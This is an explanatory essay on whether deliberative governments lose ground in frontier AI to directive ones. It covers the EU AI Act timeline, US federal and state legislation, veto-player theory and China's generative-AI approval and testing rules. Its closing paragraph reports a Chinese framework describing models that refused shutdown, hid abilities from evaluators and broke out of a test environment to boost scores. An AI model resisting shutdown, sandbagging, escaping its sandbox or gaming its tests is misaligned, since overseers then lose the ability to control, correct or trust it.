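# Deliberative and directive governance of frontier AI under great-power competition

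## Deliberative and directive government, and the claim about AI

Governments differ in how many people have to agree before they can act, and in AI policy that difference has become a matter of national strategy. Many American officials and investors believe that a state that decides slowly, through legislatures, courts and public consultation, will fall behind in advanced AI to a state that can give orders. Their opponents answer that slow decisions protect a country from irreversible mistakes. Both sides mostly have the United States and China in mind. The European Union is a third case, usually cited as an example of slow government.

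### The technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Training and running these models requires compute, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips. The American firm Nvidia designs many of the best chips, and the US government has limited their sale to China through export controls, which are legal restrictions on sales abroad. In *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, Woodhouse describes the Biden administration's reasoning that with enough top-tier chips, China could rival American frontier research, and that the resulting AI would strengthen China's armed forces.

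A company short of compute can still learn from a richer competitor. The best-known method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses a broader term, drafting, borrowed from cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader. Drafting covers everything a follower gains from the leader's progress: distillation, proven efficiency tricks, training data that costs less a few months later, published research and theft. Analysts measure a country's lead by how many months its best models come before equally capable models from another country.

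Much of the urgency comes from the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who expect the winner to take everything. They argue that progress would compound because human researchers would no longer limit the pace. Whichever country crossed that threshold first, even narrowly, would extend its lead every month and could turn it into weapons and defences that nobody else could match. That end state is called decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. Anyone who finds this plausible will worry far more about a delay of a few months than people usually do about delays in technology.

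### Two ways of deciding

In deliberative governance, a decision needs the reasoned consent of several independent bodies and is open to public challenge. In directive governance, one authority sets the aim and orders others to carry it out, with little need for consent. One can classify a decision by how many independent consents it needed, whether outsiders can contest it in public, and what it takes to revise it.

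A body counts as "independent" under the definition only if it can refuse and survive the refusal. Ten ministries that answer to the same leader therefore supply one consent between them. Political scientists call a body that meets this test, or a stage at which it can refuse, a veto point. The word "reasoned" also matters, because Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes the promise of deliberation as legitimacy that comes from reasoned public exchange. A chamber that blocks a bill without giving any argument is a veto point, but it adds very little of this legitimacy.

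The distinction between deliberative and directive government concerns how rulers reach a particular decision, so it differs from the distinction between democracy and autocracy, which concerns how they gain and lose office. An elected president who signs an executive order is acting directively. During the Second World War the American government ordered carmakers to stop building civilian cars, and it built the atomic bomb while only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. It has also acted directively in peacetime. In January 2026 the Pentagon required its organisations to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, takes as a sign of anxiety about democratic slowness. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it shut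 out everyone after what it said was about 90 minutes' warning, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

China consults more than the word "directive" suggests. Its leaders have often let a province or city try a policy before the whole country adopts it; the special economic zone at Shenzhen began that way in 1980. When the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in 2023, it invited comments, and it later dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the final text. None of the firms that commented could have stopped the rules, though. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that scholars have to infer Beijing's reasoning from public messaging and successive drafts, because they have no open hearings or comment dockets to study.

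The United States needs two rows in any comparison, since it governs AI in both ways.

| | Independent consents | Public challenge | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, by statute | House, Senate and president | Hearings, press, lawsuits; courts can strike the law down | A new statute, through the same stages |
| United States, by executive order | One official, using constitutional powers or powers that Congress granted earlier | Lawsuits, mostly after the order takes effect | A new order; a successor can cancel the old one on the first day |
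| European Union, by legislation | The Commission proposes; the Parliament and the Council of national governments must normally both agree | Consultation, parliamentary debate, suits before the Court of Justice | An amending law, through the same procedure |
| China | The party leadership, to which ministries and regulators answer | Comments on drafts and private lobbying; no independent court can annul the rules | The same authority rewrites them |

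The two modes also mix within a single law. The EU's AI Act took years to negotiate, but as Enow describes it, the Act sorts systems into risk categories with requirements fixed in advance, so a lower-risk application can go ahead quickly once it meets a baseline. US senators have been debating a law that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Another bill would let the homeland security secretary order AI products shut down. Congress would have deliberated, perhaps for a year or more, to let one official act within an afternoon. Calling the United States deliberative and China directive is therefore shorthand for how each usually settles its most important questions.

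### The argument for a deliberative disadvantage

People who think deliberation is a handicap in AI seldom lay the argument out in full. It needs four premises:

1. Deliberation delays the development or use of AI.
2. A directive rival bears no equal delay.
3. The delay is large enough to lose the lead.
4. Losing the lead is worse than the mistakes that deliberation would have prevented.

If all four hold, a deliberative state competing with a directive one should deliberate less about AI, at least until the competition ends.

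David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, has argued for most of this in public. In an exchange with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he called a proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with queueing. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes his prediction that such an agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and would handicap the country against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". That covers the delay and the rival's freedom from it. On the size of the lead, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as putting it at six to nine months, so that "every month counts". For the last premise the bluntest statement comes from Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. In ordering AI into a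 range of military systems he wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in words that Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* reproduces in order to dispute them. (Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it.)

In premise 1, "delay" means that the AI has to wait for a decision, such as a licence, a procurement approval or a court ruling. The word can mislead because people also complain of delay when rules come too late. Senator Chris Van Hollen makes that complaint when he compares the Senate to a glacier facing a torrent of AI risks, as Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA* reports. Amodei makes it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he likens political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. A slow Congress does not by itself hold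 up any model, because the companies carry on while it talks.

Let *L* be the lead in months, *d* the delay that deliberation causes at home, and *r* the rival's delay over the same period. The lead afterwards is *L* − *d* + *r*, so the deliberating country falls behind if *d* − *r* is greater than *L*. With a hypothetical lead of seven months and no delay for the rival, a four-month approval process would leave a lead of three months, while a ten-month process would put the rival three months ahead. Sacks's claim that "every month counts" is stronger than premise 3, because it implies that any shortening of the lead is a serious loss, even if the rival never catches up.

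The notation also shows an unstated assumption behind the four premises, that the rival's conduct does not depend on one's own. In the example, *r* stayed at zero whatever the value of *d*. ChinaTalk argues against what it calls a common intuition, that China would continue at more or less the same rate if the United States slowed down. If Chinese companies advance partly by copying American ones, an American delay leaves them with less to copy, and *r* rises along with *d*. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) repeats a comparison by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which the United States is a speedboat and China is the water skier it tows. A rival government might also change course deliberately, by matching the restraint or by taking advantage of it. None of this contradicts premise 2, which concerns the rival's own procedures. China could have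 no approval queue and still slow down because American companies had slowed down.

Abiri similarly breaks down what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should win first and regulate afterwards. He finds that it rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules cause enough delay to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than lightly governed deployment takes away. His target, however, is deregulation, which is only one of the remedies proposed for slow decisions. It is the one Sacks favors, since he wants fewer government decisions rather than government by command. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), written after a strong Chinese model came out, quotes his praise for "permissionless innovation", under which companies need no one's approval. Hegseth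 instead wants a single authority to make decisions faster. The same four premises can support either remedy, so the case as people usually make it doesn't settle which one to choose.

The American Mind's *How America Can Get the Edge in AI* takes the claim further. It contends that AI by its nature suits regimes that prefer "efficiency over deliberation", because the systems work best with centralised data and clearly defined objectives. If so, China would have an advantage even if Washington abolished all its approval processes. Most politicians keep to the simpler claim. Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in September 2026, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said the same month that the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. Companies have used the argument too. OpenAI told the government in 2025 that China could benefit if American firms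 had to comply with burdensome state laws. Abiri sees a similar pattern in Beijing, whose leaders describe AI as a contest among major powers and reduce procedural hurdles that might slow its development, while keeping control over political content.

### The case for slowness

The best reply to all this accepts, for the sake of argument, that deliberation delays decisions by months, that the rival does not wait, and that the lead disappears. Losing a lead puts a country in a bad position, but it may recover. It cannot recover from a catastrophic mistake, which is a decision whose harm is very large and cannot be undone. Abiri names two candidates in AI: releasing models that put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and deploying systems that people can no longer control. A lead does not protect a country from either one, because its own models can cause the harm in both cases.

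On this view, independent consent is valuable because it gives more people a chance to stop an error. A leader who needs nobody's agreement may hear only from advisers who depend on his favour. A legislature, a court and a regulator see different evidence and answer to different people, and each can refuse. Public challenge also lets the people who stand to be harmed object, and they often notice the harm first. They can object even after the decision, when there may still be time to reverse it. Enow gives the example of China's COVID-tracking apps, and writes that their false positives trapped millions in lockdowns. Such failures compound when people have no effective way to contest the results. Defenders of deliberation can therefore accept the first three premises and dispute only the last.

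Deliberation can prevent a mistake only if nobody takes the dangerous step before it ends. If a company releases a model while committees are still arguing over jurisdiction, the debate will have neither reduced the country's lead nor prevented any harm. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Phil Aroneanu of the advocacy group Irreplaceable, which wants a halt to all frontier development, argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good law. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, to Russian roulette. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

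Amodei stands between the camps. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he wants pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but he also wants the United States and other democracies to stay ahead of China. His company has proposed giving the government a standing legal power to block models that fail independent safety tests. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think that Amodei and the opponents of a moratorium both want to contain China and preserve American technological dominance.

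## Where deliberation takes time, and what has to wait for it

The first premise, that deliberation delays the development or use of AI, runs together two delays that affect a company in opposite ways. Slow rules, like those from the glacial Senate that Van Hollen complains of, leave development unregulated. Slow permission holds it up, because a finished model sits on the shelf until an official approves it. Only slow permission directly costs a country any of its lead. (Companies may also hesitate while they wait to learn what the rules will be, which is a real cost but a much harder one to measure.)

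### What a veto protects

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) tries to explain why some governments change policy less easily than others. Veto players are the people or bodies that can block a change in policy, such as the House, the Senate and the president in the United States, or each party in a coalition government. Each veto player rejects any proposal it likes less than current law. Tsebelis calls the proposals that none of them rejects the winset. When the winset is small, large policy changes are impossible, a condition he calls policy stability.

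In a made-up example, the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10, present law is at 2, and each player accepts any proposal closer to its own ideal than present law is. A House whose ideal is 6 will accept anything between 2 and 10, a Senate at 4 anything between 2 and 6, and a president at 3 anything between 2 and 4. Only a bill in that last range can pass. If voters then replace that president with one whose ideal is 1, no stricter bill can pass even though there are still three players, so the distance between players' ideals can matter as much as the number of players.

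The number of veto players can also matter less than it seems. Adding a fourth body at 5 to the original three leaves the winset unchanged, because the fourth body likes every bill that the president and the House both like. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, says that the others have "absorbed" such a player. In his European example, the number of vetoes did matter. Until 1987, the EU's Council had in practice decided by unanimity, so every national government held a veto. A new treaty that year let large majorities decide many questions. The member states then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

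Tsebelis's theory concerns how far policy can move, so it doesn't predict how long a bill will take to pass. He also declines to judge whether stability is good, since that depends on whether someone likes the current law. He cites Witold Henisz, who found in long-term data that investment and growth are higher where governments cannot easily change economic rules. If that holds for AI, some of the vetoes that frustrate safety advocates may have encouraged companies to build AI.

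The effect of a veto depends on what happens when nobody agrees. Tsebelis notes in a footnote that "default outcome" would be a more exact term for this than "status quo". In the United States, a company may train and release a frontier model by default, so the many vetoes in Congress protect the developer. A data centre does not get built by default, because the builder needs permits and a grid connection, so each veto there helps keep the site undeveloped.

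### How the AI Act lost time

The EU's AI Act is the best-documented case of a slow AI law. The dates below are from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, except the date of the Parliament's position, which is from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024).

| Stage completed | Date | Months since the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Commission publishes its proposal | 21 April 2021 | |
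| Council agrees its position | 6 December 2022 | 19½ |
| Parliament agrees its position | 14 June 2023 | 6 |
| Negotiators reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 6 |
| Council gives the last approval | 21 May 2024 | 5½ |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 2½ |

The national governments took half of the 39 months to agree on a position. The negotiation took only six months and ended with three days of marathon talks. It then took almost eight more months to check the text, vote on it again in committee and in both institutions, and publish it.

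Developers kept releasing models while the EU worked on the AI Act. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council agreed its position, and did not need EU approval to do so. The Commission had written its proposal before such products existed and had included no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators were able to add some because they were still working on the Act.

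Even the EU's rules let developers release the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for widespread harm without the Commission's prior consent. These developers must assess risks, run adversarial tests and report incidents. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence is Not a Race*, the duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*.

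The Act does contain something closer to a permission stage for systems it calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a medical device. A supplier must establish that such a system meets the requirements before selling it. The easiest way is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical specification whose users are legally presumed to comply. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing those standards, and they fell badly behind schedule.

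The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, gives some reasons for the delay. Participants from more than 20 countries had to reach consensus on highly technical texts, the first of their kind, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that drafts which did well in public consultation could skip the final formal vote, as an "exceptional and temporary measure". The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the acceleration measures could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on quality management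 in July 2026, fifteen months after the original deadline, and it took legal effect in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Other preparations were late too. According to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026), the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, and several member states had yet to name an enforcement body. Suppliers were about to have to prove compliance before anyone had published the criteria for judging it. Delays in writing the rules had not hurt companies until then, but they were about to hold up permission to market high-risk systems.

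The EU responded with an amending law, known as the Omnibus, that postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators say that the late standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. For stand-alone systems, the main duties will start more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

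The Omnibus moved quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the EU split it from a larger package to pass it in time. The amendment took eight months, compared with the 39 the same institutions had needed for the original Act. They had a narrower text, a fixed date and much less to disagree about, which fits Tsebelis's point about distance. Frontier developers gained little from the amendment because the delay covers only the high-risk chapter. It also widened the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

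### Congress stalls and the states legislate

The US Congress has been slower still. At the start of December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Much of the argument in Washington has been about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

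The FRONTIER Act, the most developed federal proposal, shows how long legislation can take in Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the first draft, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. They introduced the bill on 23 July. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in place. Obernolte had not endorsed her changes by the end of the month.

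Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. A smaller obstacle is that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel because it would intrude on their jurisdictions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A Democratic Congress will also have to deal with a Republican president, so those with the power to block legislation will soon be further apart politically.

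State legislatures have already acted on AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026. Counts of state AI laws vary with the definition used. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation cites a tally of about 100 measures in 38 states during 2025, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 bills and 131 enactments.

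Amodei, whose company supported all three frontier laws, describes them as transparency measures that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. None of the laws makes a model wait for approval. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring independent audits and letting the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This suspension power is for emergencies and would not make every model wait for approval.

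Litigation can also delay a law or narrow it. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a narrower replacement built around notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

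Companies do face costs when fifty state legislatures can each write their own AI laws. Matt Schruers, president of the trade group CCIA, says that conflicting requirements weigh most on small firms and could drive some services out of certain states. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate concerns delay in the *use* of AI, so it bears on the premise, but it rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It should carry little weight until someone independent reproduces it.

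Tsebelis predicted that when a legislature cannot act, judges and officials tend to step in. In the United States, Florida has sued OpenAI over what it calls a defective product, and presidents have governed AI by executive order. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, without a vote in Congress, issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration later restricted an OpenAI model as well.

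### Where companies do wait

Slow approval is easiest to find in fields that use AI, rather than in the development of the models. Amodei worries about medicine, where AI may soon produce many more candidate drugs than regulators can handle. He estimates that a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. Much of that time is spent on clinical trials, which provide evidence about whether the drug works. But the wait also limits how soon a country can benefit from AI in medicine, however far ahead its models are.

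Data centres matter more to frontier AI because its compute depends on them. A builder typically needs local consent for the site, environmental permits and a utility willing to supply a very large amount of power. Residents have objected to the noise and to the effects on electricity bills and water. New York's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on 4 June 2026, but the governor had not yet signed it at the beginning of July. In November voters around the country approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, by Crowell & Moring's count.

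KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) mentions infrastructure delays that "can stretch a decade or more". That phrase describes the slowest cases, not the average, and it covers projects such as pipelines and transmission lines and is not specific to data centres. Faster permitting would not remove all of the wait, because builders are also short of transformers and turbines. The evidence shows that permitting can delay the supply of power for years, but not how many months to subtract from the American lead.

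The effect on the frontier is also probably smaller than the delay at any one site, because a developer refused in New York can usually try another state. No single state therefore holds a veto, in Tsebelis's sense, over national construction. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion for 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that permits have halted construction. The companies might still have built more, or sooner, if power had been easier to get. A power line is easier to hold up because it has to cross particular places, so one objector on the route can delay everyone it would serve.

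Congress acted on this problem faster than on any question about the models. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in September 2026. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November, and it had cleared Congress by 1 December, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026). The Senate's text shortens environmental reviews and limits what opponents can take to court. It also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they require. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate from one sponsor's office that large data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over a decade, some $35 billion more than under current policy.

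A deliberative government can shorten a queue in under three months when enough of its members want to. Critics thought it had deliberated too little, because the bill was going through a Congress at the end of its term without public hearings. Oregon's senators failed to secure votes on a range of amendments. Reviews will be faster partly because the new law's opponents will have less room to challenge particular projects.

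### Acting early or acting late

Regulatory lag, the long gap between a technology and its rules, isn't simply a failure, because it is hard to know early on what a law should say. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested, users depend on the product, and any change is expensive.

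Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why the company he runs did not ask for binding federal rules in 2023 and 2024. He says the company could already see that AI might help someone make biological weapons or might escape control, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He thought a law written then might well have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. This account is convenient for him, since such a law would have bound his company, but the European record gives it some support. The Commission's early draft did not cover general-purpose models. Two years after the finished Act entered into force, legislators had to add a ban on AI tools that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

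Delay has its own risks, and Amodei now thinks governments are acting too slowly. He considers the dangers of AI clear enough to justify mandatory testing, and he fears that governments' current steps are at least a year behind the technology. Waiting for conclusive evidence is worse when the possible mistake is catastrophic, because that evidence may not arrive until the catastrophe happens.

Veto players make the dilemma worse because they can delay a good law and also preserve a bad one. Europe and Colorado both revised their AI laws within about two years, but mainly to postpone or relax duties that companies disliked. Revisions that tighten the rules may meet more resistance. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, has this in mind when he objects to freezing state laws for three years, which he told a panel in December is "a lifetime in AI." The FRONTIER Act's sponsors originally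 proposed a freeze of that length.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. On this advice, a government that expects to learn a great deal in the next few years should start with laws that require disclosure and reporting, which produce the missing information, and laws that give officials powers they can use once they have it. Detailed technical requirements can come later. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power fits this approach because Congress would decide now who may stop a model and on what finding, without having to know which model it will be.

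## How directive government handles AI in China and in Washington

An American company can normally release a finished frontier model without official approval, so approvals have so far done little to reduce the United States' lead in models. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register and test a chatbot before offering it to the public. China therefore doesn't fit the second premise of the argument against deliberation, that a directive rival faces no equal delay.

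Companies build most of China's frontier models, and those models take longer to reach the public than the more familiar picture of directive government suggests. Enow writes that Beijing can decide on a Monday to put a new model into its surveillance system and have it running nationwide by Friday. That may be possible when the state installs software for its own use.

### From national goals to technical standards

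China's central government usually starts by setting a broad goal. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan, which calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) The plan lists areas where AI should be used, including industry, science and public services, and leaves ministries and provinces to work out how. Cities then compete for AI companies, and some offer vouchers that cover part of a start-up's computing costs.

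Chinese regulators issue binding rules for companies separately, one problem at a time. The official catchphrase for this approach is *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible" (Sheehan 2026, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). Regulators began with recommendation algorithms in 2021, then moved on to deepfakes and later chatbots. Each set of rules reuses tools from earlier ones, so chatbots go through a filing procedure that regulators first designed for recommendation algorithms. China still has no general AI law like the EU's. In 2025 it added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law instead, according to Compliance Week.

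Technical standards supply most of the detail in China's AI rules. TC260, a committee guided by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), writes the most important ones. Companies take part in the drafting, so the engineers who must pass a test may have helped write it, which makes the test more practical and perhaps easier.

### The 2023 rules for generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. Consultation closed in May. Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* records that the CAC and six other agencies issued the final text on 10 July and that it took effect on 15 August. China took four months to go from a draft to a law in force, compared with 39 months for the EU's AI Act, though the Act covers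 far more.

Chinese officials softened the rules on generative AI between the draft and the final version. The draft made companies responsible for ensuring that their training data was true and accurate, which nobody training on the open internet could do. The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), calls for "effective measures" to improve the data. Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, that phrase covers nearly every public chatbot. A company that breaks the rules may receive a warning or an order to correct the problem, and in serious cases an order to suspend the service.

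Article 2 limits these rules to services offered to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that trains a model and uses it only in-house does not have to file anything under them.

The measures did not specify how to conduct the assessment. TC260 released a draft method for two weeks of comment in October 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, and published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) the following February. For half a year, companies had to pass an assessment whose published criteria were unfinished. Europe postponed its high-risk duties when it was in the same position, but the CAC approved the first group of chatbots within about two weeks of the rules taking effect.

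The current method for testing AI models in China comes from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Its drafters include Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. A company assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, puts questions to the model, and examines a sample of the answers. At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of these risks. The first risk listed is incitement to subvert state power, and others include age discrimination, defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets.

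A model cannot pass by refusing to talk about politics. The standard calls for at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and the second set must include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The standard also bars a company from training on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it contains illegal or "unhealthy" material.

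The compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions points out that the standard is formally only a recommendation. However, the standard's introduction says that it supports filing and testing, so a company that ignores it would have to satisfy the same officials some other way. In a note to its translation of the standard, the Georgetown research centre CSET asks how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

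These requirements slowed companies down at first. Sheehan writes that some waited several months for regulators to approve their models, while others saw the requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial applications. Baidu showed its chatbot to the press in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until 31 August. Regulation may account for only part of that delay, since Baidu may also have been improving the product.

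### Whether regulation held China back

When the 2023 measures took effect, China's best models were far behind the American ones. By early 2025, DeepSeek's models were good enough to wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology stocks. Sheehan bases his argument on this timing, writing that China largely caught up during the four years when it had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulation in the world.

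He credits most of China's catching up to what he calls fundamentals. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and firms like Alibaba have the engineers to build at scale. He also thinks American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year because they have more capital and compute. He does not claim that regulation caused the catching up, and he advises Washington against simply imitating Beijing. Regulation matters in his explanation mainly because of how China carried it out. In 2022 the officials who met companies about their algorithms had only a crude grasp of the technology. After years of designing tests with those companies and reviewing the results, they understood it much better, and enforcement became faster and more reasonable.

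China's progress under its approval rules doesn't show what would have happened without them. China might have caught up sooner, and one of the companies that left the field in 2023 might have built something as good as DeepSeek's models. China was also behind the United States in those years and could draw on American work. A leading country that makes its companies wait has no one ahead of it to copy. Still, the Chinese case refutes the strong claim that any country that requires approval before models are released drops out of the competition.

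The rival's delay *r* was several months for some Chinese chatbots in 2023, while the American delay *d* for comparable products was close to zero. Regulation would have lengthened the American lead if these delays had applied to the whole frontier, but they probably didn't. The 2023 measures hold up release, and a company waiting for approval can keep training, though it loses revenue and the feedback that comes from having millions of users.

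Sacks's prediction that China "will not adopt the same constraints" as the United States is partly right. AI companies in China were already waiting in a queue for approval when he made it. But the standard's list of 31 risks does not mention help with biological weapons or a model acting outside human control, and American proposals for mandatory testing are mostly about those dangers. If Congress required every frontier model to pass tests for them while Beijing kept testing mainly for political content, these tests would delay American companies but not Chinese ones.

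### New rules in 2026

Beijing has since extended the rules to harms that have little to do with censorship. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on human-like interaction services, AI that imitates a personality to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It may not offer virtual partners to minors, and after every two hours of continuous use it must remind users how long they have been talking. The highest fine is only about $30,000, but regulators can also order a service to close.

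These rules took effect on 15 July, about seven months after they were drafted in December 2025. The EU's Omnibus amendment took only slightly longer. The rules' scope also narrowed after the draft. The final text leaves out customer-service bots and productivity tools, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. The framework creates no legal duties. A foreign ministry spokesman said it sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

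| Instrument | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | Binding |
| Rules on deepfakes | In force January 2023 | Binding |
| Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Binding |
| Standard for labelling AI-generated content | In force September 2025 | Binding |
| Standard for testing generative AI | In force November 2025 | Recommended, but used in the filing process |
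| Measures on human-like services | In force July 2026 | Binding |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published September 2026 | Not binding |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers dangers that the binding tests leave out. It describes models that reportedly refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively and asks whether people will still be able to foresee and control the result. It also lists American-style export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software, so its use of "safety" covers national self-sufficiency as well as accidents.

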